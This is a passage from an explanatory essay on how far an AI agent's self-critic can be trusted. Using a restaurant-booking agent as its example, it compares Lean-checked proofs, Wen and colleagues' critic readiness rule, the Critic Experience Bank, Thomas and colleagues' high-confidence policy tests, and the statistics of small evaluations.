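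A verifier also checks a plan only against its own description of the world. Blocksworld has a complete description, so a program can check an entire plan before anyone moves a block. The booking agent has no such description of a restaurant's website. A program could compare the form's date, time and party size with the request just before the agent submits the form. This check would stop a booking for the wrong date, but it couldn't show which of three clicks is most likely to lead to a completed form.

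A model can help build the verifier. Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models could write programs to check travel plans against limits such as a budget. Someone still has to confirm that such a program is sound, and if the same model confirms this, the guarantee again depends on the model's internal knowledge.

### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematics provides an example of a sound verifier used with a much stronger model. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of how one model found the arguments for ten new results and then translated each into Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. Because this software is separate from the model, nobody has to trust the model's judgement of its own proofs.

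Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses OpenAI's larger release of 722 papers in October 2026. About 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The post also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, and recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it.

The check applies to the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from the same post about 290 of the results with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is a lesser result from the same paper, so the Lean check does not cover the conjecture.

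*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes proving a theorem from showing that a written proof of it is correct. If people have translated the theorem correctly into Lean, any proof that Lean accepts establishes it, even if the written proof has a gap. Showing that the written proof is correct is harder, because the Lean proof must also follow the same argument. The paper reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. It also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose.

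The same gap can appear in a booking. If the user has a particular branch in mind but names only the restaurant, a program may correctly confirm the date, time and party size of a booking at the wrong branch.

A list of checked successes doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of its ten results but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution.

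### A critic that earns trust one problem at a time

Where no sound verifier exists, developers can fit a critic to real outcomes and use it only where its estimates have been accurate. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trust the Critic More* while training Qwen3-4B to write proofs for about 5,200 olympiad problems.

The comparison method, GRPO, needs complete attempts of up to 50,000 tokens. In the new method, the model usually starts from a partial solution and writes 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each. The same model, prompted as a critic, estimates the final score from the end of each continuation. Training then favours the continuations whose estimates are above the group's average.

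The method uses the critic on a problem only if the problem passes a readiness rule with three parts:

1. The critic's average error over all partial solutions in the last five training steps is below 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Its error on this problem, the last time the problem came up, was below 0.18.
3. The model has already found at least one correct solution to this problem.

Until a problem passes, the model completes every continuation, and the average of the real scores shows how far off the critic was. At each step, the model also completes the continuations for a quarter of the problems that have passed, as an audit.

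The new method reached a peak score of 20.57% on a separate set of 60 olympiad problems, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less computation for writing attempts. Wen and colleagues also tested using the critic on every problem as soon as its overall error fell below 0.20. The score dropped from 13.56% to 13.10% over ten training steps. A similar run that kept the readiness rule scored 15.33% at the same point, when only 18% of problems were ready. The two runs had different starting points and the comparison is short, but the results suggest that a critic can have a low average error and still not be usable on some problems.

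An error below 0.18 does not guarantee improvement. By the earlier worst-case argument, a critic that is wrong by up to 0.18 can lower the chance of success by as much as 0.36 in a single decision. About 40% of the way through training, advantages based on the critic had a correlation of only 0.39 with those based on final scores. Final scores are also noisy, and training can average out many random errors, but an agent making a single choice on a live website can't.

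A model can't satisfy the readiness rule with internal knowledge alone, because the critic learns from final scores assigned by another model and may read an earlier correct solution while judging. The rule also requires the model to attempt the same problem more than once, which Wen and colleagues call its largest limitation. For example, a booking agent visiting a restaurant's site for the first time has no record of how well its critic judges that site.

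### Learning from the records of earlier attempts

Another approach, described in *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), leaves the model unchanged and gives its critic a memory. Before the agent takes an action, the critic estimates the probability that the action will advance the task. After the attempt, the same model reads everything that happened and labels each action as productive or not, using a majority of five votes. The software stores each action with its label, its result and the critic's original estimate. When the agent proposes a new action, the critic sees two similar actions labelled productive and two labelled unproductive.

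Zeng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a critic's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level of confidence. With GPT-5.4 on recorded web tasks, the bank cut this error from 0.318 to 0.176. Correct labels would have cut it to 0.169, so the model's own labels did almost as well on these tasks. On phone tasks, the model's labels achieved 61% of the possible improvement.

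Better calibration doesn't necessarily help the critic choose between actions. In the web test, an action counted as correct only if it matched the recorded human one, and 19.4% did. A critic that gave every action a confidence of 0.194 would have no calibration error, but it couldn't tell good actions from bad ones. The bank improved the critic's ranking much less than its calibration, raising the chance that it ranked a correct action above an incorrect one from 67.2% to 70.4%. When the software kept only the half of the actions with the highest confidence, 28.8% of them were correct. Under a more lenient judge, the bank's critic ranked a productive action above an unproductive one 83.5% of the time.

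The effect on whole tasks was small. In a simulation, a perfect reviewer corrected the three steps with the lowest confidence in each task. The success rate was 23.7% with the experience bank and 22.8% with the best other confidence measure. It was 34.9% when the steps were chosen with knowledge of the true errors. The simulation assumed that correcting one step would not change later steps.

The bank contains evidence that the model did not have before it acted, such as a page that failed to load. But the model interprets that evidence itself. If it takes a confirmation page as proof of success without noticing that the date is wrong, it stores "Find a table" as a productive action, and the mistake affects its later judgements.

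### Accepting a new policy only after a test

Developers can also get a guarantee without trusting the critic, by testing the agent and critic together. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, the user chooses a minimum level of performance and an acceptable risk, δ. The software either returns a new policy or reports that it found none. The chance that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. For example, if the minimum is the old agent's success rate and δ is 5%, the chance that it returns a policy worse than the old one is at most 5%.

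The software first sets aside four-fifths of the recorded attempts. It uses the other fifth to find one promising policy, then tests that policy once on the attempts it set aside. Testing two policies on the same attempts could double the risk of accepting a bad one.

The recorded attempts come from the old agent, so the software has to reweight them. If the old agent opens the date menu half the time and the new one does so 80% of the time, an attempt with that click counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as much. The weights multiply across steps, so fourteen such steps would give one attempt a weight of about 720, and a few such attempts could dominate the result. For a long task, running the new agent directly is usually more practical.

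With δ at 5%, the strictest version of the method used 900 recorded attempts to improve a policy for a simulated car. Versions that made further statistical assumptions needed as few as 50 attempts in some tests. In three sets of experiments, including one with real advertising data, the method wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time.

This guarantee makes no assumption about why the new policy is better, so it would apply whether the critic has good judgement or helps by accident. However, it requires data on outcomes, which a model judging its own actions does not have.

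### What fifty tasks can show

Suppose a developer runs the booking agent on 50 tasks, once with its self-critic and once without, and the outcome changes on 18 of them. If the critic rescues 10 attempts and spoils 8, the success rate rises by 2/50, or 4 percentage points. Only the tasks whose outcomes change provide evidence about which version is better. If the critic has no effect overall, each change is equally likely to go either way, and the 95% margin is

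1.96 × √18 / 50 = 0.166,

or about 17 points. The result is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 21.

A test of this size can detect a large drop in the success rate. If the critic turned 4 failures into successes and 14 successes into failures, the success rate would fall by 20 points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. Such a test would probably have detected the 26-point loss that one agent had when a critic undid its actions. But it can't distinguish a 3-point gain from a 3-point loss.

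The developer would need about 1,540 tasks to reduce the margin to 3 points, assuming outcomes changed at the same rate. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point effect would require about 3,140 tasks. These numbers are large partly because outcomes vary between runs even without a critic. If 11 of 50 outcomes change for that reason alone, the margin is already 13 points.

A developer who requires 95% confidence that the critic does no harm would also reject many useful critics. With 50 tasks and 18 changed outcomes, a critic would pass only if the success rate rose by at least 14 points. A critic with a true benefit of 3 points would pass about one time in ten. In the other nine, the developer would have to run the agent without the critic, or set a lower minimum and accept a small possible loss.

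Passing the test also guarantees only a better average over tasks like those in the test, not an improvement on every kind of booking.

### Why the assurance lapses

The statistical guarantee assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the test tasks and that the environment responds to actions as it did before. Thomas and colleagues state this assumption and warn that their guarantee is only approximate when the assumption is false. They mention that companies often retrain their ad-selection software daily because conditions change.

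A booking agent's conditions change as well. A restaurant site may move its buttons, or users may start asking for bookings in another country. The developer may replace the model, which changes both the agent and its self-critic. If the new model fails on fewer tasks, a critic that passed the old test may now cause more failures than it fixes, even if its recovery and disruption rates stay the same.

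The developer can test again after each change, but every test is another chance to accept a harmful critic. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2015 paper's limit on the total risk over k tests from 2δ to kδ, where δ is the risk allowed in each test. Ten tests at 5% each therefore allow up to a 50% chance of at least one wrong acceptance. To keep the total at 5%, the developer must limit the risk of each test to 0.5%, which takes about two and a half times as many tasks per test for the same margin.
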